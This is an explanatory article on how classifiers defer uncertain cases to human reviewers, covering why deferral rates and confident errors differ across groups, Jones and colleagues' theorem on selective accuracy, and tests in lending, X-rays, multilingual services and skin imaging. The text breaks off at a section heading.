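# Unequal deferral rates and who carries the cost of AI caution

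## How uncertain cases are passed to people, and what that costs them

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications into low and high risk, or online comments into acceptable and abusive. An ordinary classifier answers every time, even when its answer is little better than a guess. Many organisations therefore let the program decide only the cases in which it has high confidence and pass the rest to a person. This is called deferral, though researchers also call it abstention, rejection or selective prediction. The idea is older than most of modern machine learning, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work on it by Chow and by Hellman in 1970.

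Deferral raises a question of fairness when a program has low confidence about some groups more often than others, because members of those groups wait for a human decision more often. If the program often has high confidence about members of a group and is wrong, they receive bad decisions that nobody reviews. A group's deferral rate alone does not show whether deferral leaves its members better or worse off, since a reviewer may correct a mistake that the program would have made, or may add a delay and a new mistake.

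### From a score to a queue

Suppose a bank's classifier predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. It uses patterns in past loans to compute a raw number for each answer, say 2.2 for "will repay" and 0 for "will default". A standard function, the softmax, then raises the constant *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. This gives two positive numbers that add up to one, here about 0.90 and 0.10. The classifier picks the answer with the larger number and uses 0.90 as its confidence score.

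*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) puts this score on a different scale. For a choice between two answers, it defines confidence as ½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the softmax probability of the chosen answer. Confidence is zero when *p* is 0.5, about 1.1 at 0.90 and about 2.3 at 0.99. The order of the cases stays the same, so a cut-off on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other.

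Other systems score a case by running it through the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. "Learning to defer" methods also take account of the person who would receive the case. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods, including a learning-to-defer method that scores each case by the difference between the classifier's confidence and the output of a model of human error.

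The operator then sets a confidence threshold. The program decides cases at or above the threshold and defers the rest. In the basic arrangement that Jones and colleagues study, the program has no information about which group a person belongs to, and the same threshold applies to everyone.

The threshold depends on which costs the operator wants to reduce. Hendrickx and colleagues assign a cost to each possible result: a correct decision, a deferral and a wrong decision. Let a correct decision cost nothing, a deferral *C<sub>r</sub>* and a wrong decision *C<sub>e</sub>*. If *p* is the true probability that the program is right, deciding costs (1 − *p*)*C<sub>e</sub>* on average, so deferral costs less whenever *p* < 1 − *C<sub>r</sub>*/*C<sub>e</sub>*. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.90. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention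 for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also includes the reviewers' error rate. If reviewers get 5 per cent of their cases wrong, and those mistakes cost as much as the program's, the threshold in this example drops to 0.85. The operator sets all these costs, so the days an applicant loses count only if the operator includes them. Many operators skip this calculation and set the threshold to defer as many cases as their staff can handle.

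A deferred case goes into a queue for a human reviewer, and what the reviewer sees varies. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "selective abstention", in which the reviewer gets the case without the program's prediction, from "selective friction", in which the prediction is shown with a warning that confidence is low. Some systems can only approve or defer. For example, the American company Anterior sells software that checks requests for health insurance cover before treatment. It either recommends approval or escalates the request to a human reviewer, and never recommends refusal.

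### What to count

The deferral rate is the share of a group's cases that the system passes to a person. If it passes on 30 of the 200 applications from one district, the district's deferral rate is 15 per cent. Papers often report the complement, here 85 per cent, as "coverage". Selective accuracy is the share of the cases it decides itself that the system gets right. If it gets 153 of the other 170 applications right, its selective accuracy is 90 per cent. The remaining 17 are confident errors, which are wrong decisions made with confidence above the threshold. For example, if the system turns down an applicant who would have repaid, with a confidence of 0.97, no person reviews the decision.

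Selective accuracy can mislead on its own, because a system that defers almost everything will rarely be wrong. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) provides an example from factory inspection. With a threshold of 0.90, the classifier deferred 237 of 270 test images of surface defects (87.8 per cent) and made no mistakes on the other 33. Its selective accuracy was therefore 100 per cent, though with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 89 per cent. The classifier would have made two mistakes if it had decided all 270 images itself, so inspectors had to look at 237 images to catch two mistakes.

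The same arithmetic can hide a large burden when the cases are people's requests. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines programs that decide who may use a computer resource. One program wrongly refused only 5 in 100,000 valid requests but sent 75.7 per cent of valid requests to human review. Its refusal rate alone would make it look nearly perfect. The paper recommends reporting the two rates separately, and shows that the best program changes five times as the assumed penalty for a deferral rises from zero to about a fifth of the penalty for a refusal. It gives no single figure for the overall burden because it had no data on how long reviews took.

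An operator can cap the error rate of every group and still serve the groups unequally, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges about its own method. Under the same cap, a group on which the model makes more errors gets fewer answers.

### Whether the score means what it appears to mean

The calculation above assumed that a score of 0.90 means a 90 per cent chance of being right. A system is well calibrated when its confidence scores match its actual results, so that it is right in 80 per cent of the cases it scores at 0.8. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026), on software that identifies microscopic algae and defers doubtful specimens to a specialist, treats calibration as necessary for a trustworthy threshold. A simple rescaling of the scores can improve calibration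 without changing any of the program's answers.

A poorly calibrated system defers too few cases if it is overconfident and too many if it is underconfident. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked language models to state their confidence in their own answers. On a benchmark of questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence was 10.1 percentage points above its accuracy, and the widest gap was 59.6 points. Answers with higher confidence were usually more accurate, so the scores were still informative, but they could not be read as probabilities. The factory classifier, by contrast, was underconfident on the 14 images to which it gave a confidence below 0.60. Its confidence on them averaged about 0.51, but it got 12 right.

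A system can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for a minority. For example, suppose it gives a score of 0.90 to 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and is right for 91 per cent of the first group and 81 per cent of the second. It is then right for 90 per cent of all 1,000 people, which matches the score.

Some systems express uncertainty through a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a clear photograph of a squirrel the list may hold one species, and for a blurred one it may hold five. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain how to build one. The operator sets aside some labelled cases, perhaps 500, that the program did not see in training, and records the softmax number that the program gives to the right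 answer in each. For a 90 per cent target, the operator finds the level that about 90 per cent of those numbers exceed. For a new case, every answer above that level goes on the list. Longer lists signal more uncertainty, and a system can defer whenever the list holds more than one answer. ("Coverage" has a second meaning here, as *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) points out: the share of lists that contain the right answer, which has nothing to do with the share of cases that the system decides itself.)

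The 90 per cent is an average over everyone, so coverage can fall short for particular groups. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, built such sets to predict what 4,591 American survey respondents expected from AI. Their best model met the target overall, with 90.5 per cent of sets containing the true answer. The figure was 86.7 per cent for Black respondents with a college degree and 92.3 per cent for respondents in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education.

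### Where the uncertainty comes from

Low confidence can have different causes, which affect what an operator could do about a long queue. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that both have the answer "head" or "tail": how a coin will land, and what the Swahili word *kichwa* means. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle only the second. Researchers call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, or reducible, and uncertainty in the case itself aleatoric, or irreducible.

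A bank that has lent to few recent immigrants has reducible uncertainty about them. If an applicant's income really could go either way next year, that uncertainty is irreducible. But which kind it is depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of cases that overlap when the program has one fact about each case and separate cleanly when it has a second. If a model is too simple for its task, a better model will help but more data will not. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers define uncertainty, notes that they disagree about which kind this is.

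Collecting more data is also a limited remedy, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small construction. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden fact determines the answer in a second region, from which there are no data. More examples from the first region don't reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single example from the second removes it. When the second region supplies a small share of the data, the amount needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. This suggests that if an operator has few records of some group and keeps deferring its members, collecting ten times as many records of its usual customers may do nothing for them.

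How much review can achieve also depends on why the program was uncertain. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred photograph as the program may do no better, but one who can telephone the applicant or examine the patient can get information the program lacked.

### What deferral costs, and what it can buy

Most obviously, people whose cases are deferred lose time. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, the company's study of its own product, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) write that the clinical review of one insurance request takes a trained reviewer tens of minutes, in addition to the paperwork, and that delays can postpone tests and treatment. They compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and found similar error rates for women and men (5.8 and 6.3 per cent), younger and older adults, and poorer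 and richer patients, but had too little data on race to draw a conclusion. Their error rate combines wrongful approvals with unnecessary escalations, so two groups could have the same rate even if one had more unnecessary escalations and therefore more waiting.

The same wait is harder on some people than on others. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes that institutions deliberately slow down the submissions they receive, acknowledges that waiting is harder for applicants with disabilities, those who live far from an office and those in low-income countries. People with money can hire someone to wait for them. When review requires further documents or an appointment, the deferred person also faces extra work, fares and lost wages.

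Deferral also exposes a person to someone else's judgement. Sargeant and colleagues describe a lender refusing a loan applicant whom the model rates, with low confidence, as a good risk. The lender may know something the model does not, or may be prejudiced. They also argue that on social media, groups whose posts go to moderators more often may get less consistent decisions. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns of a privacy risk in lending, where the pattern of deferrals could leak demographic information because a review is itself a clue to who the applicant is.

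The operator's main cost is the staff time spent reviewing deferred cases, and it automates to save staff time. It therefore has a reason to keep the review queue short, which leaves more of the system's confident errors uncorrected.

But deferral can also lead to a better decision. Pesenti and colleagues set three deferral methods to pass on about a tenth of a collection of chest X-rays. The methods deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the images that showed a collapsed lung, a condition present in only 3.2 per cent of the training images. Most patients with a collapsed lung would be glad of this very unequal rate, provided that the doctor reads the image promptly and well. However, an unbalanced queue can make reviewers worse at recognising the cases that fill it. In the same paper, 226 people sorted pictures of galaxies, and those whose queue consisted mostly of smooth galaxies recognised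 62 per cent of the smooth ones, compared with 72 per cent among people with a balanced queue.

### Two groups under one threshold

Deferral rates differ more between some groups than others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied programs that predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, using a single threshold that deferred about 20 per cent of predictions. Rates hardly differed by gender, at 19 to 22 per cent, but they ranged from 15–18 per cent among younger pupils to 22–29 per cent among older ones. The paper does not call this unfair, because no group was deferred more often than the difficulty of its cases would explain. Whether difficulty justifies the differences depends on the fairness criterion used.

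In an invented example, group A has 9,000 people and group B has 1,000. The same threshold applies to everyone and defers 10 per cent of A and 25 per cent of B to human review. The automated decisions are wrong for 2 per cent of A and 6 per cent of B. Review takes ten days, and automated decisions are immediate.

| | Group A | Group B | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
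| Deferred | 900 | 250 | 21.7% |
| Decided automatically | 8,100 | 750 | 8.5% |
| Wrongly decided by the system | 162 | 45 | 21.7% |
| Average wait, whole group | 1 day | 2.5 days | |

B makes up a tenth of the people but more than a fifth of both the deferred and the wrongly decided. The operator's summary would still look respectable, with 11.5 per cent of cases deferred and a selective accuracy of 97.7 per cent. B's two shares are the same because a member of B is 2.5 times as likely as a member of A to be deferred (25 against 10 per cent) and also 2.5 times as likely to receive a confident error (4.5 against 1.8 per cent). Three quarters of B do not wait at all and one quarter wait the full ten days, which the average wait does not show.

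The extra caution towards B does not result in fewer confident errors for B than for A, because the same score can correspond to a different risk of error in each group. The same people can therefore be harmed by both the caution and the errors.

Whether the 250 deferred members of B are better or worse off for being deferred depends on how often the reviewers are wrong, which none of these figures measures. Suppose the system would get 30 per cent of the deferred cases wrong in either group if it had to decide them itself, and reviewers get 10 per cent wrong. Review then prevents 50 wrong decisions in B, or 5 for every 100 members, but only 2 for every 100 in A, so the group that waits more also gains more. If reviewers instead get 40 per cent of these cases wrong, with the same deferral rates and waiting times, review adds 25 wrong decisions in B, or 2.5 for every 100 members, compared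 with 1 for every 100 in A.

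## Mathematical analysis of one threshold applied to unequal groups

A single threshold applied to everyone can leave one group with both more deferrals and more confident errors. Jones and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2021) worked out when this happens by analyzing how a group's selective accuracy changes as the operator raises the threshold and defers more cases. Selective accuracy usually rises for the population as a whole, but it may rise slowly or even fall for a group that the system serves badly.

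### How a threshold divides a group's cases

The analysis uses one number for each case, the margin, which equals the confidence score if the prediction is right and minus the confidence score if it is wrong. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, a softmax probability of 0.88 is a confidence of 1, so the margin is 1 if the prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. Researchers can calculate margins for test data but not for new cases, because the calculation requires the right answer.

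A threshold *τ* divides the margins into three ranges. The system correctly decides cases with margins of *τ* or more, makes confident errors on those with margins of −*τ* or less, and defers the rest. Raising the threshold widens the deferral range by the same distance on both sides.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of a group's cases with a margin of *x* or less. The group's share of confident errors is then *F*(−*τ*), its share of correct automated decisions is 1 − *F*(*τ*), and its deferral rate is *F*(*τ*) − *F*(−*τ*). Its selective accuracy is

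*A*(*τ*) = (1 − *F*(*τ*)) / (1 − *F*(*τ*) + *F*(−*τ*)).

With a threshold of zero the system decides every case, so *A*(0) is the accuracy without deferral.

### The theorem

Raising the threshold slightly removes correct decisions with margins just above *τ* and errors with margins just below −*τ*. Selective accuracy rises if this removes a larger fraction of the remaining errors than of the remaining correct decisions. Whether it does depends on the shape of the margin distribution.

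Jones and colleagues assume that the distribution of margins is symmetric around its mean *μ* and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of *F* is concave to the left of *μ*. So with each equal step outward along the left tail, the probability remaining in the tail falls by at least as large a fraction as in the step before. Normal distributions, uniform distributions and equal mixtures of two normal distributions with the same spread are all left-log-concave.

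Under these assumptions, if *A*(0) ≥ ½, then *A*(*τ*) never falls as *τ* rises. If *A*(0) ≤ ½, then *A*(*τ*) never rises. Deferral therefore helps selective accuracy in a group that the system gets right more than half the time, and hurts it in a group that the system gets wrong more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also prove a converse for symmetric distributions. If selective accuracy never falls as *τ* rises for any left- or right-shifted copy of the distribution with *A*(0) ≥ ½, the distribution must be left-log-concave.

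The dividing line is 50 per cent because half of a symmetric distribution lies above its mean, so a group's accuracy exceeds 50 per cent exactly when its mean margin is above zero. The point −*τ* is then further from the mean than *τ* is, which puts the errors in the thinner tail, and each increase in *τ* removes a larger fraction of the errors than of the correct decisions. When the mean is below zero, the correct decisions are in the thinner tail and shrink by the larger fraction instead.

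### Three groups with normal margins

Suppose groups P, Q and R have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 but different means, and the threshold is 1. The counts are rounded.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy without deferral | 84% | 60% | 31% |
| Correct automated decisions, per 100 members | 50 | 23 | 7 |
| Deferred, per 100 members | 48 | 67 | 62 |
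| Confident errors, per 100 members | 2 | 11 | 31 |
| Selective accuracy | 96% | 68% | 18% |
| Accuracy the system would have had on the deferred cases | 72% | 56% | 39% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.1 removes 21 per cent of P's remaining errors and only 8 per cent of its correct automated decisions. For R, it removes 11 per cent of the errors and 18 per cent of the correct decisions.

R's selective accuracy falls from 31 to 18 per cent, but the system makes only 31 mistakes per 100 members, compared with 69 without deferral. The percentage falls because the system also withholds 24 of the 31 correct decisions it would have made. Whether R's members gain overall depends on the reviewer of the 62 deferred cases, who must get more than 39 per cent of them right to reduce the total number of mistakes in R. For P, the reviewer must get more than 72 per cent right. A fall in selective accuracy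 therefore means that the unreviewed decisions have become less reliable, but it does not prove that deferral harms the group.

A group's deferral rate is a poor guide to how accurate the system is for that group. Q and R have similar rates, although the system is about twice as accurate for Q. A group with a mean margin of −1 would have exactly the same deferral rate as P, 48 per cent, but without deferral the system would be right for that group only 16 per cent of the time.

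### Where the assumptions fail

Real margin distributions are often skewed, and Jones and colleagues extend the theorem to those skewed consistently in one direction. If accuracy rises under a symmetric distribution, it still rises after stretching the right tail (more confident correct decisions). If accuracy falls, it still falls after stretching the left tail (more confident errors).

Neither result covers a group with accuracy above 50 per cent and a long left tail of confident errors. As an extreme case, suppose the system is right about 70 members of a group with a confidence of 1, and wrong about the other 30 with a confidence of 2. Its accuracy is 70 per cent if it decides every case, but with a threshold of 1.5 it decides only the 30 that it gets wrong. In two of the five datasets that Jones and colleagues tested, the worst-served group had a milder version of this shape, and its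 accuracy first rose and then fell as deferral increased.

The theorem also gives only the direction of change, not its size. Jones and colleagues studied only selective accuracy and left the downsides of deferral and the fairness of unequal deferral rates to later work.

### Five datasets

Jones and colleagues used datasets in which earlier researchers had found misleading cues, features that usually appear with the right answer in the training data but have no necessary connection to it. They trained standard networks to minimise average error, then examined the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy without deferral.

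CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. Most of the blond people are women, and blond men make up fewer than 1 per cent of the training images. The network misclassified more than half of the blond men when it could not defer. Its accuracy on them fell as deferral increased, which the theorem predicts.

On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, deferral helped every group, but very unevenly. The worst group consisted mostly of sentence pairs that were logically neutral but contained words such as "never" or "nobody", which the network associated with contradiction. When the system deferred half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 20.

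In the chest X-ray test, which is closer to a decision about people, the network had to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often drain the fluid through a tube, so many X-rays that show the condition also show a tube or another device. The network learned to rely on the devices and did worst on patients who had fluid but no device. Detection matters most for these patients because they may not have been diagnosed or treated. Deferring more cases improved accuracy only slightly for them, and at some thresholds reduced it. However, Jones and colleagues had deliberately strengthened the cue by selecting training images so that 90 per cent showed either both fluid and a device or neither, so the test demonstrates how the failure works but does not measure how often it happens in hospitals.

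Results were also mixed for photographs of birds, where the misleading cue was a background of land or water, and for online comments. The researchers got similar results when they measured confidence by switching off random parts of the network instead of using softmax scores.

### Comparison with an even-handed system

A group's accuracy can rise while the group falls further behind other groups. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical "group-agnostic reference", which makes the same number of correct and wrong automated decisions at each threshold but ignores group membership. It draws the correct decisions at random from all the cases the system would get right without deferral, and the errors at random from all those it would get wrong.

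Suppose a population is 90 per cent P and 10 per cent Q, with the same normal margins and threshold as before. The real system has a selective accuracy of 68 per cent for Q and defers 67 per cent of Q's cases. The group-agnostic reference would have a selective accuracy of 84 per cent for Q and defer 59 per cent of Q's cases. Q therefore gets more deferrals and less reliable automated decisions than it would from an even-handed system.

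The "Robin Hood" reference favours the worst group more. It also keeps the total numbers of correct and wrong decisions, but distributes them to make the groups' accuracies as equal as possible. In the example, it could bring both P and Q to 94 per cent. Both references serve as benchmarks that nobody could build in practice, because they require knowing the right answer for every case, and Robin Hood also requires knowing each person's group. On the worst groups, the real systems did substantially worse than the group-agnostic reference, which did far worse than Robin Hood.

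Jones and colleagues prove that matching the group-agnostic reference is difficult. Let *f*(0) be the density of a group's margins at zero, and assume that the system is right more than half the time in every group. The worst group can keep up with the reference at all thresholds only if

*f*<sub>others</sub>(0) / *f*<sub>worst</sub>(0) ≤ (error rate of the others) / (error rate of the worst group),

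where the error rates are those without deferral. At a threshold just above zero, a group's deferral rate is proportional to *f*(0). The condition therefore means that if the worst group has three times the error rate of the others, the system must start by deferring its members at least three times as often. In the example, Q has 2.5 times P's error rate but only 1.6 times as many cases near zero, so it falls behind. If the two distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only in their mean, the worst group does no better than the reference at any threshold. The X-ray data came close to this pattern.

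A system has to defer members of a badly served group much more often than other people for the group to gain as much accuracy as an even-handed system would give it. Equal deferral rates prevent this whenever error rates differ, which complicates any judgement based on deferral rates alone.

### Training for the worst-served group

Large gaps without deferral make the condition hard to meet, so Jones and colleagues tried to close those gaps during training with Group DRO, a method that minimises the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the people the system later assesses.

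With Group DRO, the results were much more even across groups. Accuracy in the worst groups rose steadily with deferral, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained for the birds and the X-rays. Group DRO is designed only to equalize performance without deferral, but it also made the groups' margin distributions more alike, which explains the improvement. This result may not carry over to other training set-ups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) found that Group DRO spoiled deferral on online comments.

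### Tests on newer models

Jones and colleagues tested networks that are now several generations old. *The Margin Knows the Background* repeats the bird test with three models that classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. In one version, the models chose between the words "waterbird" and "landbird". All three got more than half of the automated cases wrong in their worst group, and that group's error rate rose as deferral increased from about 10 to about 30 per cent of cases: from 57 to 61 per cent in the first model, from 73 to 79 in the second and from 51 to 53 in the third. In another version, the same models compared the same pictures with the names of 200 species, which made them more accurate. The worst group's error rate then fell as deferral increased, from 31 to 24 per cent in the first model, from 30 to 21 in the second and from 6.7 to 3.5 in the third. The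 theorem would lead one to expect this reversal near an error rate of 50 per cent.

A more accurate model did not always defer more evenly. A larger version of one model raised accuracy from 84.5 to 95 per cent, but the share of cases automated in the most-deferred group went from 13 percentage points below the average to 32 points below. A larger version of another model narrowed this gap from 22 to 9 points. The groups in these tests are combinations of birds and backgrounds, so the figures do not measure how the models treat people.

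Unequal deferral can also harm a group when the system makes few confident errors. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services that choose an answer from a fixed list and give a probability for each option. They sent each service the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, with a threshold of 0.9. OpenAI's service deferred 41 per cent of the English requests, 64 per cent of the Swahili ones and 73 per cent of the Javanese ones. No service got more than 8.2 per cent of its automated decisions wrong in any language. OpenAI's service correctly classified one question about the time in all three languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

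Lower accuracy outside English explains part of the difference. But even among requests that a service answered correctly in both languages, the English version passed the threshold 9 to 12 percentage points more often on average. Correct answers in other languages have margins closer to zero, and there is no large tail of confident errors on the other side of zero. The harm to speakers of those languages is mostly unnecessary waiting. OpenAI's service had the right answer but deferred anyway on 32 per cent of all Swahili requests, compared with 22 per cent of English requests.

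When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, fitted to an error rate of 5 per cent, the services still automated 17 to 19 percentage points more of the English requests than of those in the average other language, so a fixed threshold does not fully explain the gap. Poor translation from English does not fully explain it either. When native speakers wrote the requests in 16 African languages, the services automated 25 to 33 points more of the human English translations than of the originals.

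A threshold that works on average can also stop working when the population changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports tests in which one threshold was meant to keep the error rate of automated answers below 10 per cent. The groups were kinds of question, and when their mix changed, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47 per cent of trials.

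### Where unequal uncertainty comes from

Jones and colleagues leave open why groups have different margins. The most familiar reason is a shortage of training examples. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested a network on three collections of X-rays and found consistently poorer results for younger and older patients, who were underrepresented in the training data. Sargeant and colleagues argue that uncertainty is concentrated in underrepresented groups, and that this is why deferral can widen gaps in accuracy. Uncertainty is only part of the explanation, because the worst-performing groups in the five datasets had disproportionately many confident errors, which would not have been sent to a reviewer.

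Misleading cues explain the confident errors better. *The Margin Knows the Background* tested this by pasting the same birds onto different backgrounds to make 23,176 pictures. Swapping a land background for a water background, or the reverse, changed the models' confidence in their original answer 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as swapping in another background of the same type. The background cue also increased the number of cases deferred for review. Among birds that the models classified correctly, a bird on its usual type of background had a higher confidence score than one on the other type about 70 per cent of the time. When the background doesn't match the bird, the model may classify the picture by the bird with low confidence, so that a correct answer is deferred, or by the background with high confidence, so that nobody reviews the error.

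The usual way of choosing a model does not prevent it from relying on such cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models trained in the standard way still exploited them, and that accuracy in minority groups was consistently poor. The researchers had chosen models by their accuracy on validation data that contained the same cues, so models that relied on the cues scored well. The effect was largest where the cue was most strongly linked to the answer.

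Noisy records can also cause uncertainty, and they can make a test misleading. In the Group DRO experiments, accuracy in two MultiNLI groups dropped when the system deferred about 80 per cent of cases. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples from these groups in which the model had the highest confidence and found that 17 were mislabelled, so many of the apparent confident errors were probably mistakes in the records. If one group's records contain more mistakes than another's, the system may look worse for that group than it is. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), however, compared how often radiologists disagreed with the majority reading of a chest X-ray, found no disproportionate disagreement for any group of patients, and concluded that noisy labels were probably not a major cause of its accuracy gaps.

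Even accurate records may not be enough to determine how uncertain a prediction should be. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) gives the example of two students with the same average test score. One gets nearly the same result every time, while the other's results vary widely with circumstances at home. An analyst with only one test result per student cannot distinguish this variation from differences between students. If such variation is more common in one group, a well-calibrated system will make less certain predictions about that group's members.

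### Disagreement between equally good models

A prediction can also depend on which examples are in the training data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models of the same type on different random samples from COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether American defendants will reoffend. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split almost evenly on another, whose prediction therefore depended on which model an operator happened to pick.

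They measure this with "self-consistency", the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If *B*<sub>0</sub> models give one answer and *B*<sub>1</sub> the other, out of *B* in total, it is

1 − 2*B*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

The value is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests, a more flexible type of model, about half the people in the COMPAS test data had a value below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The distribution was practically the same across racial groups. In an older set of American census records used to predict income, the models disagreed more about men than about women.

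Cooper and colleagues then built a system that takes the majority answer of 101 models and defers a case when self-consistency is below 0.75, which means that at least 87 models must agree before it decides a case. On the census data, a typical single model was wrong 17 per cent of the time. The combined system was wrong in about 8 per cent of the cases it decided, and would have been wrong in close to 40 per cent of those it deferred. The deferral rate was high, particularly for men. When they averaged groups of models first and then checked whether the averages agreed, deferrals were fewer and more equal, but the error rate on the cases the system decided rose to 14 per cent.

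They argue that passing more of one group's cases to people is better than giving that group more inaccurate and arbitrary predictions, and they report that large differences in deferral rates were uncommon in their data. After deferral, error rates were nearly equal across groups in almost all their tests, even without a method to enforce fairness. But deferral did not always narrow the gap. On mortgage applications from New York, the rate of wrong negative predictions fell from 10.1 to 3.3 per cent for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4 to 2.2 per cent for others, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

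Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that self-consistency can also miss errors, because all the models can agree and be wrong. If every sample of the training data contains the same misleading cue, every model is likely to learn it. Disagreement between models is therefore better for finding people about whom the data contain too little information than people about whom the data are misleading.

### Whether deferral makes outcomes more equal

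Rosenblatt and Witter tested several deferral methods, including the one by Cooper and colleagues and a related one from *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021). Deferral reliably reduced errors. It also changed statistical parity, the difference between groups in the share of favourable predictions, but the difference grew or shrank unpredictably, much as it did when the system deferred people at random.

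On one set of census data, the method of Cooper and colleagues deferred 11 per cent of cases and reduced the error rate from 22 to 19 per cent. The rate of favourable predictions differed between groups by 18 percentage points without deferral, 19 with this method and 17 with random deferral. These changes are within the normal variation between runs. On five of the six fairness measures in this test, the best result came from a method that decided every case.

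Rosenblatt and Witter note that this seems to contradict a main claim by Cooper and colleagues. Part of the conflict arises because Cooper and colleagues looked mainly at differences in error rates, and two groups can have equal error rates while one still receives far fewer favourable predictions. Part of their improvement also comes from combining many models, which reduces errors even before the system defers anyone. But these differences do not fully explain the conflict, because Rosenblatt and Witter found a similarly erratic effect on a measure based on error rates. An operator therefore has to check whether deferral narrows the gap between groups, using the measure that matters for the decision.

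The researchers also compared the people whose cases remained automated with the whole population. With one exception, the differences were small, but the characteristics that differed most tended to be protected ones, such as sex and marital status. For some people, the uncertainty estimates from the two disagreement-based methods changed drastically when the researchers altered only the maximum depth of the models' decision trees, a setting with little effect on accuracy. Whether such a person waits for a reviewer can therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to their case.

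## Tests on stored skin images

Programs that look for cancer in pictures of skin are less accurate on dark skin than on light, so they seem likely to defer at unequal rates. Researchers have tested deferral on large collections of stored images, but no study appears to have reported deferral rates by skin type with enough cancers to make those rates interpretable. The existing tests show which errors deferral catches and which it misses.

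### Accuracy by skin tone

In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) combined 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images. Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They grouped patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest skin) to type VI (darkest). The AUROC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, so the programs would wrongly rank about 11 per cent of malignant-benign pairs on lighter skin and 18 per cent on darker skin.

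The size of this gap is uncertain. The estimate rests on only six of the 18 studies, and Tjiu and Lu list skin tone as a proxy measure for two of them. One of the two, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, enrolled 1,716 patients in Germany, of whom 37 had type IV skin, three type V and three type VI. Elsewhere, the review lists another of the six as reporting only accuracy. The review also gives 1,850 as the number of test images in a collection called Diverse Dermatology Images, whereas *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) counts 656 in the complete collection.

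Newer models can still do badly on the darkest skin. The SkinGPT-R1 paper tested two medical models that work with images and text, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med. Both scored lowest on type VI, the darkest skin type, at 28.1 and 9.8 per cent respectively.

Who waits for a reviewer depends on how confident the program is when it makes its extra mistakes on dark skin, so a gap in accuracy does not determine who waits. The AUROC cannot show this either, because it measures only how well the program ranks lesions, regardless of where the operator sets the threshold.

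### Deferring the least certain fifth

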